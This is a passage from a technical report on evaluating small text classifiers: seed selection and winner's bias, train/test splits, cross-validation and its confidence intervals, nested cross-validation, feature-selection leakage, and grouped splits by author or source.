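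The chosen model's score on a separate test set is free of this bias, but only until developers start using test scores to choose models too. Van der Goot (2021), in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, warns that researchers compare more and more models on the test data, which makes test scores less reliable. The paper proposes a fourth set, the tune set, for picking the best version of a model during training, so that the development set remains fit for comparing different models. In van der Goot's experiments, models performed about equally well with and without a tune set, so the benefit is more trustworthy comparisons. With 200 documents, a fourth set may take more data from the other sets than this benefit justifies. Nested cross-validation serves a similar purpose without setting texts aside permanently.

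### Choosing among random seeds

Some developers train the same model with several random seeds and keep the run with the best validation score. The runs often have nearly the same true accuracy, in which case almost all of the apparent gain is winner's bias.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, fine-tuned the base version of BERT 1,000 times on MRPC, a small dataset for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores did only 0.09% better than average on the test set. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.80 points on the test set, but Jordan estimates it would be only 0.21 points on unlimited new data. By this estimate, real differences between runs account for about 7% of the variance in test scores.

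The larger version of BERT was an exception. Its test scores had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, and Jordan estimates that real differences between runs had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, accounting for 86% of the variance. Fine-tuning this model is unstable, and a validation set can help identify and discard the runs that go badly wrong.

For tasks with two categories, Jordan derived that the scores of equally good runs on n texts should have a variance of about (error rate)/2n. This assumes that the runs are well calibrated as a group, meaning that if 30% of them assign certain texts to author A, then A wrote about 30% of those texts. The formula closely matched the spread on 511 image classification tasks. For an error rate of 10% and 50 validation texts, it gives a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so the best of ten equally good seeds would score almost 5 points above their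 average. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that none of the five seeds tried was consistently best across language tasks, contrary to a popular belief that seed 42 works especially well.

Models trained with different random seeds can vary widely in accuracy on texts from a new source, as the 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues showed. Jordan found the same pattern in 1,000 image classifiers. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on photographs like those in the training set and 0.257 on sketches.

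Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, traced such differences to pretraining. They trained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of cities, varying only the seed, and then fine-tuned each to compute an angle defined by four cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. Median accuracy on new examples of this kind was 89%. On examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and a model's accuracy on unmixed examples did not reliably predict its accuracy on mixed ones. For most models, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. The task was artificial, but if real models behave the same way, a developer who downloads one pretrained model and tries many fine-tuning seeds may never find a run that generalises well.

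Choosing a seed by its validation loss may help little when the test texts come from a different source than the validation texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activations of Google's Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For each design, they tried 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, a weighted error rate. All the test sets differed from the training and validation data, for example in containing much longer prompts. Compared with a middling seed, the chosen one lowered the test loss by a median of 0.003 across designs. Switching from the simplest design to the best lowered it by 0.039, 13 times as much. The seed that did best on the test data was often far better than the one chosen by validation. Part of that gap must be winner's bias, since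 the best of 100 test scores is partly due to luck.

### Standard, random and deliberately hard splits

Many public datasets come with a standard split, which lets researchers compare their results with earlier ones. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, argue that years of competition on one split can reward systems that happen to suit it. They retrained six programs that label each word's part of speech, whose developers had all claimed record accuracy on the same collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles. On the standard split, every difference in accuracy between the six was statistically significant.

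Gorman and Bedrick then repeated the comparison on 20 random splits. Most of the ranking stayed the same, but the Stanford tagger, which had scored higher than the LAPOS tagger on the standard split, was significantly better on only one of the 20. On a version of the articles with more consistent labels, it was significantly better on none and scored lower on 14. Gorman and Bedrick therefore recommend testing any claimed improvement on several random splits and correcting for the number of tests.

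They also noticed that scores were slightly higher on random splits. They attribute this to random splitting spreading sentences from one article across the training and test sets. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in a single training article and only once in the test set. A random split would probably put some of those 15 in the test set, where they would be easy for a program trained on the others.

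Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) argue in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits overstate performance on new data, which is what users care about. For seven language tasks, they compared scores on random splits and on two kinds of deliberately hard split with scores on new samples that a user would expect the system to handle, such as later headlines from the same sources or articles from another news agency. One kind of hard split trains on short sentences and tests on long ones, and the other tests on a cluster of examples chosen to be unlike the rest. Scores on random splits were too high for all seven tasks. Scores on the clustered splits came closer on average, but were still too high for four. The table gives scores for three of the tasks, measured as improvement over a simple baseline (1 is perfect).

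| Task | Random split | Long sentences | Unlike cluster | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Classifying news headlines | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Detecting two swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |

Random splits could also rank two versions of a program in the wrong order. Removing the final layer of the part-of-speech program lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952, but raised its score on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930.

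The evidence that random splits are too optimistic is stronger than the evidence that hard splits are a good substitute. Much of the average advantage of hard splits comes from two tasks, including the one with swapped words, in which the new samples came from a different collection of books. On the other five tasks, the average squared distance from the new-sample score is about 0.005 for random splits, 0.004 for clustered splits and 0.009 for splits by sentence length. Søgaard and colleagues prefer several independent test sets and recommend hard splits only where such sets are not feasible.

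How hard a split is also depends on the method and the task. *Splytters* (2026), which describes a software library for making such splits, reports one method that was among the three hardest on average for text classification but lowered the score by only one point on finding names in text. A low score on a hard split is therefore a warning that the classifier may fail on new texts, but it does not estimate accuracy in any particular target source.

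The two sides are partly answering different questions. Repeated random splits can show whether one classifier reliably beats another on texts from the training source, while new samples show how well a classifier works elsewhere. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of the debate, concludes that the choice of split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. A hard split helps a developer who is worried about shortcuts only if it breaks the link between the shortcut and the label. In the sailing-and-chess corpus, training on short texts and testing on long ones would probably leave "boat" as good a clue to the author as before, so the classifier would rely on it again.

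## Cross-validation: what it estimates and when it misleads

With a single split, holding out more texts makes the score more precise but leaves fewer texts for training. Cross-validation avoids this trade-off by testing on every text while still training each classifier on most of them. It works well when the developer has fixed the classifier's features and settings in advance, but it can mislead badly when the developer also uses it to choose them.

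### The procedure

On 200 texts, k-fold cross-validation with k = 10 works as follows:

1. Shuffle the texts and divide them into ten parts, called folds, of 20 texts each.
2. Set one fold aside and train the classifier on the other 180 texts.
3. Label the 20 texts in the fold and count the errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other nine folds, training a new classifier from scratch each time.
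5. Divide the total number of errors by 200.

The developer then usually discards the ten classifiers, trains a final one on all 200 texts and reports the cross-validation error rate alongside it. Classifiers tend to improve with more training texts, so an error rate from classifiers trained on 180 texts is usually a little too high for the final one.

Leave-one-out cross-validation sets k equal to the number of texts. With 200 texts, it trains 200 classifiers on 199 texts each and tests each on the one remaining text. This nearly removes the bias from smaller training sets, but it takes 20 times as many training runs as ten-fold cross-validation and can give a misleading estimate. Suppose authors A and B wrote 100 texts each, and a useless classifier always predicts whichever author is more common in its training set. Leaving out a text by A leaves 99 by A and 100 by B, so the classifier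 predicts B. Leaving out a text by B makes it predict A. It therefore gets all 200 texts wrong, although its true error is 50%. Stratified folds, which contain the same share of each category as the whole sample, avoid this problem.

The score also depends on how the shuffle assigns texts to folds. *Estimating misclassification error*, a simulation study, describes repeating cross-validation 10 to 30 times with new folds as accepted practice. Averaging the results reduces the variation caused by shuffling, but not the variation caused by which 200 texts were collected.

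### The average model and the model in hand

A developer about to use a classifier wants to know that classifier's error. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) show in *Cross-validation* that the procedure is better at estimating the average error of models trained in the same way on other samples of the same size from the same source.

Their proof covers least-squares regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, and assumes normally distributed noise with the same spread for every case. The fitted model's true error then depends only on its weights, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the differences between observed and fitted values. For given features, the weights and residuals are statistically independent, so the estimate contains no information about whether this sample produced a lucky or an unlucky fit. Cross-validation on a second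 dataset with the same features but fresh noise would estimate the first model's error equally well.

For logistic regression, Bates and colleagues have simulations but no proof. In the simulations, the cross-validation estimate followed the fitted model's error only weakly and was slightly closer to the average error across training sets.

The distinction matters little if every sample would produce a similar classifier. It matters more when training is unstable, as it was for the larger version of BERT in Jordan's experiments, because a cross-validation average cannot show whether the final run went badly.

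One remedy is to keep a classifier trained on a single split and combine its own held-out error with the cross-validation average. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, do this with a weighted average, which in its simplest form is

estimate = (s/v + m/t) / (1/v + 1/t)

Here s is the classifier's held-out error, v is the sampling variance of s, m is the average error over many random splits, and t is the variance in true error between the models from those splits. If the models are much alike, t is small and the combined estimate gives most of the weight to m. In a test on bicycle rentals, with 80 training cases and 220 held-out ones, the combined estimate was off by about 5% less than either the held-out error or the cross-validation average alone. The gain was modest, and the task was to predict a number from weather and calendar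 data rather than to classify text.

### Why the usual interval is too narrow

The 200 results are not independent, so a confidence interval should not be computed from them as it would be for a validation set of 200. Any two of the ten training sets share 160 of their 180 texts, so the ten classifiers tend to make similar mistakes. Each text is also a test text in one fold and a training text in the other nine.

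Let a₁ be the variance of the error on a single text, a₂ the covariance between the errors on two texts in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance for two texts in different folds. With n texts and k folds,

variance of the score = [a₁ + (n/k − 1) × a₂ + (n − n/k) × a₃] / n

The usual interval uses only a₁ and leaves out the covariances a₂ and a₃. With 200 texts and ten folds, the full formula adds 19 times a₂ and 180 times a₃, so even tiny covariances matter. If every pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.005, the true variance is about twice the usual estimate. A single run of cross-validation cannot supply the missing terms, because Bengio and Grandvalet proved earlier that no unbiased estimate of the variance can be computed from one run.

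Bates and colleagues simulated a dataset with 90 cases and 1,000 features, only four of which were related to the label. They trained a regularised logistic regression and used cross-validation to compute 90% intervals for its error, which should miss the true error 10% of the time. The intervals missed it 31% of the time and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended 10%. Small text corpora also have far more features than cases, although word counts behave differently from the simulation's independent, normally distributed features.

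Their repair estimates the error of cross-validation directly. It holds out one fold, runs cross-validation on the remaining folds, then trains a model on all of those remaining folds and tests it on the held-out one. The squared difference between the two results combines the error of cross-validation with the sampling noise of the held-out fold. Subtracting an estimate of the noise leaves the part of interest:

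squared error of cross-validation ≈ average of (inner estimate − held-out error)² − average of (variance of held-out errors / fold size)

The averages cover all folds and about 200 reshuffles. In a fuller run of the same simulation, the ordinary intervals failed to contain the fitted model's error 28% of the time. The repaired intervals failed 13% of the time, but were about 1.5 times as wide. The ordinary intervals failed less often on real data. With 50 radar measurements of corn and oat fields, they failed 14% of the time, compared with 8% for the repaired ones.

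Nested cross-validation needs many training runs. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, put the number at L × K(K + 1)/2 for K folds and L reshuffles, which is 11,000 for ten folds and 200 reshuffles. That took about ten seconds for the logistic regression in the simulation, but it is too many runs for most projects that fine-tune a language model. Cao and Stringer found a shortcut that needs only one fit, but it works only for certain regression models with squared error, which excludes logistic regression.

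Bates and colleagues call their scheme nested cross-validation, but the name more often refers to a procedure for getting a score that isn't inflated when the developer has used cross-validation to choose features or settings. This report uses the more common meaning from here on.

### Overfitting the selection criterion

Developers usually run cross-validation for many combinations of settings and keep the best, so the winning score tends to be too high, as it would with a single validation set. Cawley and Talbot showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010) that this search can also make the chosen classifier worse.

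One experiment used 1,000 samples of 64 points, drawn from a known distribution so that the true error could be computed. For each sample, an optimiser adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to lower its four-fold cross-validation error. On average, that error kept falling throughout the search, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because later adjustments fitted chance patterns in the 64 points. Training a model for too long has the same effect, but here it happened even though the classifier was always scored on points it had not trained on.

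Cawley and Talbot then compared two versions of a classifier on 13 benchmark datasets, a simple one with a single scale setting for all features and a flexible one with a separate setting for each feature. Setting all the scales equal makes the flexible version identical to the simple one, so with ideal settings it could never do worse. But the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible version on only one. On the heart dataset, which has 170 training cases and 13 features, the flexible version had the better leave-one-out score but a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version.

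Tuning separate weights for words, character n-grams, punctuation and sentence length on a few hundred documents carries the same risk. Cawley and Talbot suggest tuning fewer settings, penalising extreme values, stopping the search early or averaging over several good settings.

Tuning on all the data before cross-validation can have a small effect on the reported score. In one comparison across 13 datasets, tuning just two settings this way always gave a lower error than tuning them inside each fold, but the difference was less than a quarter of a percentage point on ten datasets and at most 1.2 points. Biases of this size matter mainly for comparing classifiers, since good classifiers often differ by no more than that.

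Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, found a much larger bias under harsher conditions. They generated datasets of 40 cases, 20 in each category, with 6,000 features of pure noise, so the true error of any classifier was 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier and recorded the lowest cross-validated error for each. It averaged 37.8% for a classifier that compares each case with the average of each category, and 41.7% for a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest cases. On more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 points too low. They selected the support vector machine's features afresh in every fold, so its bias came from tuning alone.

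Searching over more classifiers can produce an even lower cross-validation error. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (Cory-Wright and Gómez, 2025) cites an experiment by Rao and colleagues in which choosing among 100,000 classifiers on random labels gave an average leave-one-out error of 16.8%.

Varma and Simon solved this by treating the search as part of training and repeating all of it inside each fold. This is nested cross-validation, and *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* notes that the statistician Mervyn Stone had already described it under another name. On a version of the data with ten informative features, nested cross-validation gave an average error of 35.3%, close to the true 32.0%. On pure noise it gave 54.2%, slightly too high. Varma and Simon attribute the excess to training on 39 cases instead of 40, but an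 extra case of pure noise would not help a classifier. A likelier cause is the leave-one-out trap described earlier, because their outer loop left out one case at a time from two equal groups.

### Choosing features before making the folds

A more damaging mistake is to select features on the whole sample and then cross-validate. Suppose 200 documents have random labels and, as in the earlier example, 1,000 words each occur in five documents. About 59 of those words will occur in only one category by chance. Suppose the developer keeps just those 59 and then runs ten-fold cross-validation.

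When one of the five documents containing such a word is in the held-out fold, the others are usually in the training set and all have the same label, so the classifier learns to weight the word towards that label. The held-out document has that label too, because the developer chose the word partly for occurring there. If the words are spread independently, about 78% of the documents contain at least one of the 59 words and get the right label. Guessing on the rest brings the accuracy to about 89%, although no classifier can predict these labels better than a coin toss. This is a case of leakage, in which information about the evaluation texts reaches the training or selection of the model.

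Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, separated the effect of feature selection from that of tuning. Their data were pure noise with 50 features, two equal categories and between 20 and 1,000 cases, so an unbiased validation method should give an accuracy of about 50%. They tested a support vector machine and a logistic regression, each with its own feature selection method, and repeated every test 50 times. The logistic regression, for example, used the ten features whose averages differed most between the categories.

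| Validation method | Features chosen on | Settings tuned on | Accuracy on pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-fold after all choices | All cases | All cases | Well above 50%, even with 1,000 cases |
| Partly nested | All cases | Training part only | Significantly above 50% at every sample size |
| Partly nested | Training part only | All cases | Near 50%, but significantly above it at 56% of sample sizes for the support vector machine and 2% for logistic regression |
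| Nested | Training part only | Training part only | About 50% |
| Single training/test split | Training part only | Training part only | About 50% |

Vabalas and colleagues conclude that k-fold cross-validation is biased, but their results suggest that the bias comes from choices made before it, since nested cross-validation also uses k folds and was unbiased even with small samples. Selecting features on all the cases biased the estimates far more than tuning on all the cases did.

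The bias of k-fold after selection grew with the number of features per case, which ranged from one third to 20 in the tests. A corpus of 200 documents with 20,000 words has 100 features per case, well beyond that range. The bias was smaller when some features were informative. In a test where ten of the 50 features differed between the categories, accuracy measured without this bias rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% with around 700 cases. With fewer than 60 cases, k-fold after selection often gave an accuracy of 100%.

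The same paper surveys 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, with a median of 80 participants. Studies with larger samples tended to report lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size. If all the studies had validated their classifiers properly, larger samples should have given equal or better accuracy. Faulty validation is a plausible explanation, but the correlation does not prove it, because small studies with poor results may have gone unpublished and larger studies may have included more varied participants, who are harder to classify.

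### Nested cross-validation for a TF-IDF classifier

Suppose a developer has 200 documents and wants to train a logistic regression on TF-IDF features. The open choices are words or character trigrams, three possible numbers of features to keep, and four strengths of regularisation, which makes 24 combinations. With ten outer folds and five inner folds, the procedure is:

1. Set aside one outer fold of 20 documents and don't use it until step 5.
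2. Divide the other 180 documents into five inner folds of 36.
3. For each of the 24 combinations and each inner fold, build the vocabulary, compute the document frequencies, select the features and train the classifier on 144 documents, then test it on the other 36. This takes 120 fits.
4. Take the combination with the best average score and repeat the whole preparation and training with it on all 180 documents, which takes one more fit.
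5. Label the 20 documents from step 1 and count the errors.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for the other nine outer folds and divide the total number of errors by 200.

This takes 10 × 121 = 1,210 fits and produces a score but no classifier to use. To get a classifier, the developer runs the search once more on all 200 documents, which adds 121 fits for a total of 1,331. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation would need only those last 121. For logistic regression on 200 documents, the extra fits take little compute. Fine-tuning a language model takes much more, and even with only three candidate settings and five outer and five inner folds, the total is 96 training runs.

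Every step that uses the documents to set a value belongs inside the folds. These steps include building the vocabulary, setting a minimum word frequency after looking at the data, computing document frequencies, selecting features, tuning, and choosing the probability threshold for a positive answer. Rules fixed in advance, such as converting text to lower case or removing words on a published list, can stay outside.

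Leakage is worst in steps that use the labels. Computing document frequencies on all 200 documents does not use the labels, and its effect is usually small. A word found in two of the 200 gets a weight of log(200/2), or 4.6. If one of those two is in the held-out fold, the weight should be computed from the 180 training documents as log(180/1), or 5.2. The difference favours neither category. Vabalas and colleagues did not test such steps, though they warn that normalising features or removing outliers on the pooled data could also bias the score. Keeping these steps inside the folds takes little extra work, so there is no good reason to leave them outside.

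The search may choose a different combination of settings in each of the ten outer folds. The nested score therefore describes the whole procedure of searching and training, and large differences between the chosen settings are a sign that the search is responding to noise. The score also covers only the choices made by the program. A developer who adds a new type of feature after a disappointing nested score and runs everything again reintroduces winner's bias, because that choice was made outside the folds.

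### Choosing a model without nesting

Wainer and Cawley (2018) argue in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* that a developer who only wants to pick a good classifier can usually skip the nesting. Optimistic scores don't harm the choice if the bias is about the same for every candidate.

Wainer and Cawley compared ordinary and nested cross-validation for choosing among 12 learning algorithms on 115 datasets. They split each dataset in half six times, used one half to choose an algorithm with each method, and measured the accuracy of both choices on the other half. The two methods chose the same algorithm 62% of the time, against 8% expected by chance. The average difference in accuracy between the two choices was smaller than the typical gap between the nested cross-validation estimate and the accuracy on the other half, so they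 consider it too small to matter in practice.

This is compatible with Cawley's earlier warnings, because choosing a classifier and reporting its accuracy are different tasks. Wainer and Cawley accept that the ordinary score is too optimistic, and they limit their advice to algorithms with few settings (the ones they tested had one to three). Even in that range, the bias differed slightly between algorithms. Gradient boosting, which had one more setting than the two algorithms closest to it, ranked first on ordinary scores but third on nested scores.

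None of the 115 datasets came from text classification, and Wainer and Cawley note that the bias of ordinary cross-validation generally shrinks as datasets grow. Their result therefore supports skipping nested cross-validation less strongly for 200 documents and thousands of words than for a large table of measurements. A reasonable compromise is to compare a short list of simple models with ordinary cross-validation, always selecting features inside the folds, and then report the chosen model's accuracy from nested cross-validation or an untouched test set.

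Nested cross-validation corrects the score but leaves the choice of settings as it was. Cory-Wright and Gómez try to improve the choice itself by preferring models that change little when some of the training data disappear. For each fold, they compare the model trained on all the data with the model trained without that fold, and average the absolute change in loss over all cases. The instability of a candidate is the largest of these averages. They then choose the settings that minimise

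cross-validation error + weight × instability

An outer cross-validation loop sets the weight on instability, and a weight of zero gives ordinary cross-validation. Suppose one candidate has an error of 0.10 and an instability of 0.08, and another has an error of 0.11 and an instability of 0.02. With a weight of 0.5, the totals are 0.14 and 0.12, so the second candidate is selected despite its higher error.

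On 13 regression datasets, this reduced the average test error by 5.6% for a sparse linear model and 6.8% for decision trees. For the linear model, ordinary cross-validation had underestimated the test error by 12.3%, while the new procedure overestimated it by 5.8%. Cory-Wright and Gómez also proved, for a simplified form of regression, that the penalty helps when the signal is weak compared with the noise and hurts when the signal is strong. Weak signals are common in small text samples, and a classifier that depends on words found in two or three documents would probably be unstable in their sense. But none of their datasets contained text, and their models predicted numbers rather than categories.

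### The assumption about future texts

All these procedures estimate error on future texts from the same source as the sample. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* states that, in its field, a cross-validated error rate applies to future samples only if the relation between their measurements and their category stays the same. The interval formulas also assume independent cases. Chapters of one novel or posts by one person violate this assumption unless the folds keep related texts together.

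In the sailing-and-chess example, random folds put A's sailing texts and B's chess texts in nearly every training and test part. A classifier that relies on the word "boat" therefore scores about 95% in both ordinary and nested cross-validation, and a corrected interval would be centred near the same figure. On texts from the target source, that classifier does no better than guessing. A stability penalty would not help, because "boat" remains just as predictive when a tenth of the texts are removed.

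## Splitting by author, topic or source

In a grouped split, texts that share an author, a work, a topic or a source form a group, and the developer puts each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. The score then measures performance on new groups instead of new texts from familiar ones. A classifier that relies on the word "boat" passes cross-validation with random folds, but a grouped split might reveal this reliance.

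### The independent unit

Whatever will be new to the classifier when it is used should also be new to it in the test. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a guide mainly for biomedical researchers, calls this the independent unit. The right unit depends on what the classifier is for. If a forum needs to classify future posts written by its current members, it can split its posts at random. If it needs to classify posts by people who join next year, it has to split by member, putting all of each member's posts in either the training set or the test set.

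Suppose a corpus contains ten novels, two by each of five authors, and a developer cuts each novel into 40 passages. The dataset has 400 rows, but the rows come from only ten books and five authors.

| Split | What is new in the test | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by passage | Passages | Accuracy on other passages from the same ten books |
| By book | Books | Accuracy on other books by the same five authors |
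| By author | Authors | Accuracy on writers the classifier has never seen |

With random ten-fold cross-validation, when a passage is tested, about 35 of the other 39 passages from its book are in the training set. A classifier can then identify the author from a character's surname. Splitting by book removes that cue, but not the subjects an author keeps returning to. Splitting by author cannot test attribution, because the correct author would not be among the categories the classifier learned, but it suits authorship verification or sorting novels by genre.

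A random split can make a classifier look accurate even when the labels are random. Suppose a coin toss decides each book's label, and all 40 of its passages get that label. A classifier that recognises the book behind 90% of the test passages and guesses on the rest scores 95% on a random split. On a split by book, its expected accuracy is 50%. To check for leakage, Baygin and colleagues recommend shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole analysis, after which accuracy should fall to chance. To detect this problem, the developer has to shuffle the labels of whole books, because after a passage-by-passage shuffle, passages from one book would no longer share a label.

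Related texts also make a score less certain. For N texts in groups of about m, Baygin and colleagues give the approximation

effective sample size ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation within a group. Taking ρ as the correlation between the results on two passages from one book, the 400 passages are worth the following:

| ρ | Effective number of passages | Standard error at 80% accuracy |
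|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 2.0 points |
| 0.1 | 82 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 12.6 |

Cutting each book into 80 passages would double the number of rows, but at ρ = 0.5 the effective number would stay at about 20.

### Making a grouped split

Grouped k-fold cross-validation differs from the ordinary kind only in how it fills the folds:

1. Give every text a group label, such as its author's name.
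2. Sort the groups by size and put each in turn into the fold that has the fewest texts so far.
3. Train and test on the folds as in ordinary cross-validation.

Leave-one-source-out cross-validation treats each source as one fold, so five sources require five training runs. A grouped split takes no more runs than a random one with the same number of folds. If the developer also tunes settings, the inner folds of nested cross-validation need the same grouping. Otherwise, as Baygin and colleagues point out, the inner search can favour settings that exploit resemblance within groups, even though the outer score stays free of leakage.

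When groups differ in size, there are two ways to combine the results. With e errors among the n texts of each of G groups,

pooled error = (sum of all e) / (sum of all n)

equal-group error = (sum of all e/n) / G

If a classifier mislabels 18 of 180 texts from one forum and 10 of 20 from another, the pooled error is 14%, while the average of the two forums' error rates is 30%. The pooled error is suitable for predicting performance on new texts with the same mix of forums. The average is a better guide to performance on a typical new forum, although two forums are far too few to estimate it well.

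Texts often belong to several groups. A forum post has an author and a thread, and a developer may want both to be new in the test. Putting all posts that share an author or a thread into the same group can fail, because threads link their authors together, and in an active forum nearly every post ends up in one group. The developer can instead choose the test authors first, then delete from the training set every post in a thread where they appear. This shrinks the training set but ensures that it shares no authors or threads with the test. Splitting by topic is also difficult because topics with different names can still share much of their vocabulary.

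### When there are few groups

When a corpus has few groups, a split can leave a category missing or underrepresented in the training or test set. If only one author writes satire, holding out that author leaves no satire to train on. Stratified grouped folds keep each group whole and balance the categories as far as possible, but a category can appear in every fold only if it appears in at least as many groups as there are folds. It is even harder to balance other characteristics too. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) describes a benchmark of online posts that keeps each user on one side of the split and balances the labels but not the users' countries, because full balancing would have discarded most of the examples.

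Small imbalances in the training data can also distort the score. In the ten-novel corpus, holding out one book at a time leaves its author with 40 training passages and every other author with 80, which biases the classifier against the correct author. Using two folds, each with one book by every author, avoids this.

Holding out whole sources also makes the result very uncertain. Baygin and colleagues constructed an example with three hospitals in which a classifier scored 93.0% when random folds mixed the hospitals, but 89%, 80% and 61% when each hospital was held out in turn. The average of those three scores is 76.7%, and the textbook 95% interval for their mean runs from 41% to 112%, which is too wide to be useful. If ten hospitals varied as much, the interval would extend about 10 points either side of the average, and with 30 it would extend about 5. With only a few sources, the separate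 scores are more informative than any interval.

Two more of their examples show the same pattern. Accuracy fell from 97.0% to 71.0% when all of one person's brain activity recordings had to be on the same side of the split, and from 95.0% to 81.5% when the images of a patient's two eyes had to be. They chose all these figures for teaching, so the examples illustrate the mechanism but aren't evidence of how large the drop usually is.

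### How much random splits inflate scores

Measurements on real text vary widely. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) retested two detectors of hateful tweets. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (Elangovan, He and Verspoor, 2021) tested three models that find protein interactions in biomedical documents. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (Utsa, 2026) trained a classifier to recognise posts from anxiety forums on Reddit. *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Hammad and Rababah on mental-health posts.

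| Task | Texts kept together | F1, ungrouped split | F1, grouped split | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, first detector | Same user | 73.1 | 43.9 | Arango and colleagues |
| Hate speech, second detector | Same user | 79.6 | 34.9 | Arango and colleagues |
| Protein interactions, BioBERT | Same document | 77.9 | 64.4 | Elangovan and colleagues |
| Protein interactions, recurrent network | Same document | 71.7 | 58.7 | Elangovan and colleagues |
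| Protein interactions, convolutional network | Same document | 69.9 | 56.1 | Elangovan and colleagues |
| Mental-health posts | Same original post | about 96 | 67 | Hammad and Rababah, cited by Boulila and colleagues |
| Anxiety posts | Same author | about 90 | 89.3 | Utsa |

The hate-speech detectors originally scored even higher. When Arango and colleagues replicated the published procedures, they got macroaveraged F1 scores of 93.1 and 94.5. One procedure had learned its word features from the test tweets as well as the training tweets. The other had duplicated hateful tweets before splitting the data, so identical tweets ended up in both the training and test sets. Correcting these mistakes gave the scores in the table for ungrouped splits.

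Arango and colleagues then found that two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets. A rule that only recognised those two users would have had an F1 of 87. The grouped split had to keep at least 85% of each category in training, so both users stayed there. The test therefore measured how well a model trained largely on two people's hate speech recognised everyone else's. The first detector found 15.4% of the hateful tweets by new users and the second found 3.5%. The ungrouped scores are not exactly comparable, because they cover three categories (racist, sexist and neither) and the grouped scores cover two.

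Both detectors also did badly on a separate collection of tweets, with F1 scores of 47.5 and 47.2. The grouped split predicted these scores much better than the ungrouped split, although it underestimated the second detector's score.

In the protein data, the same sentence can occur several times with a different pair of proteins marked each time, so a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. Elangovan and colleagues measured this overlap by matching each test example with the most similar training example. Similarity in three-word sequences averaged 73 out of 100 for random splits and 21 for splits by document.

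Overlap between training and test texts does not always affect accuracy. When the test examples in SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, were split into four equal groups by similarity to the training data, BERT's accuracy was between 92.8% and 94.1% in every group, with no steady rise as similarity increased. The similarity measure is also a poor guide for sentiment because it scores "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" as a perfect match. A search for similar wording can therefore flag sentences with opposite meanings.

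A search for near-duplicates can miss related texts. Boulila and colleagues studied 262,276 Reddit records, of which 113,081 were altered versions of other posts, added to enlarge the dataset. In a random split, a search for near-duplicates flagged 29.1% of the test records. Tracing each altered version back to its original showed that 50.2% of the test records were related to a record in the training set. Even among the test records that the search did not flag, the figure was 30.0%. Anyone who paraphrases, translates or cuts up texts to get more training examples therefore needs to record where each one came from and split the originals into training and test sets first. Boulila and colleagues could not check whether posts in the two sets shared an author.

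The anxiety classifier lost less than a point. Its anxiety posts came from 86,880 people who averaged fewer than two each, so there was little to gain from recognising an author. It also used only 13 features, such as the rate of first-person pronouns and the length of the post, which could hardly identify anyone. However, the comparison may understate the effect, because the control posts had no consistent user names and it is unclear how Utsa could have split them by author.

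These results suggest that the inflation is largest when each group has many texts, the group nearly determines the label, and the features can identify the group. A small authorship corpus with thousands of word or character features often meets all three conditions.

The problem is not limited to text. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews of errors in 17 scientific fields and found leakage in every one, affecting 294 papers. The total covers eight types of leakage, including selecting features on all the data and having duplicates, related texts or related patients on both sides of a split. They call it a lower bound because most of the reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. They did not draw a representative sample, so the total can't be used to estimate the share of papers affected.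 They also don't count people or units shared across a split as leakage if the claim is about data with the same dependence, as with the forum that only needs to sort posts by its present members.

### A held-out source tests only the differences in the corpus

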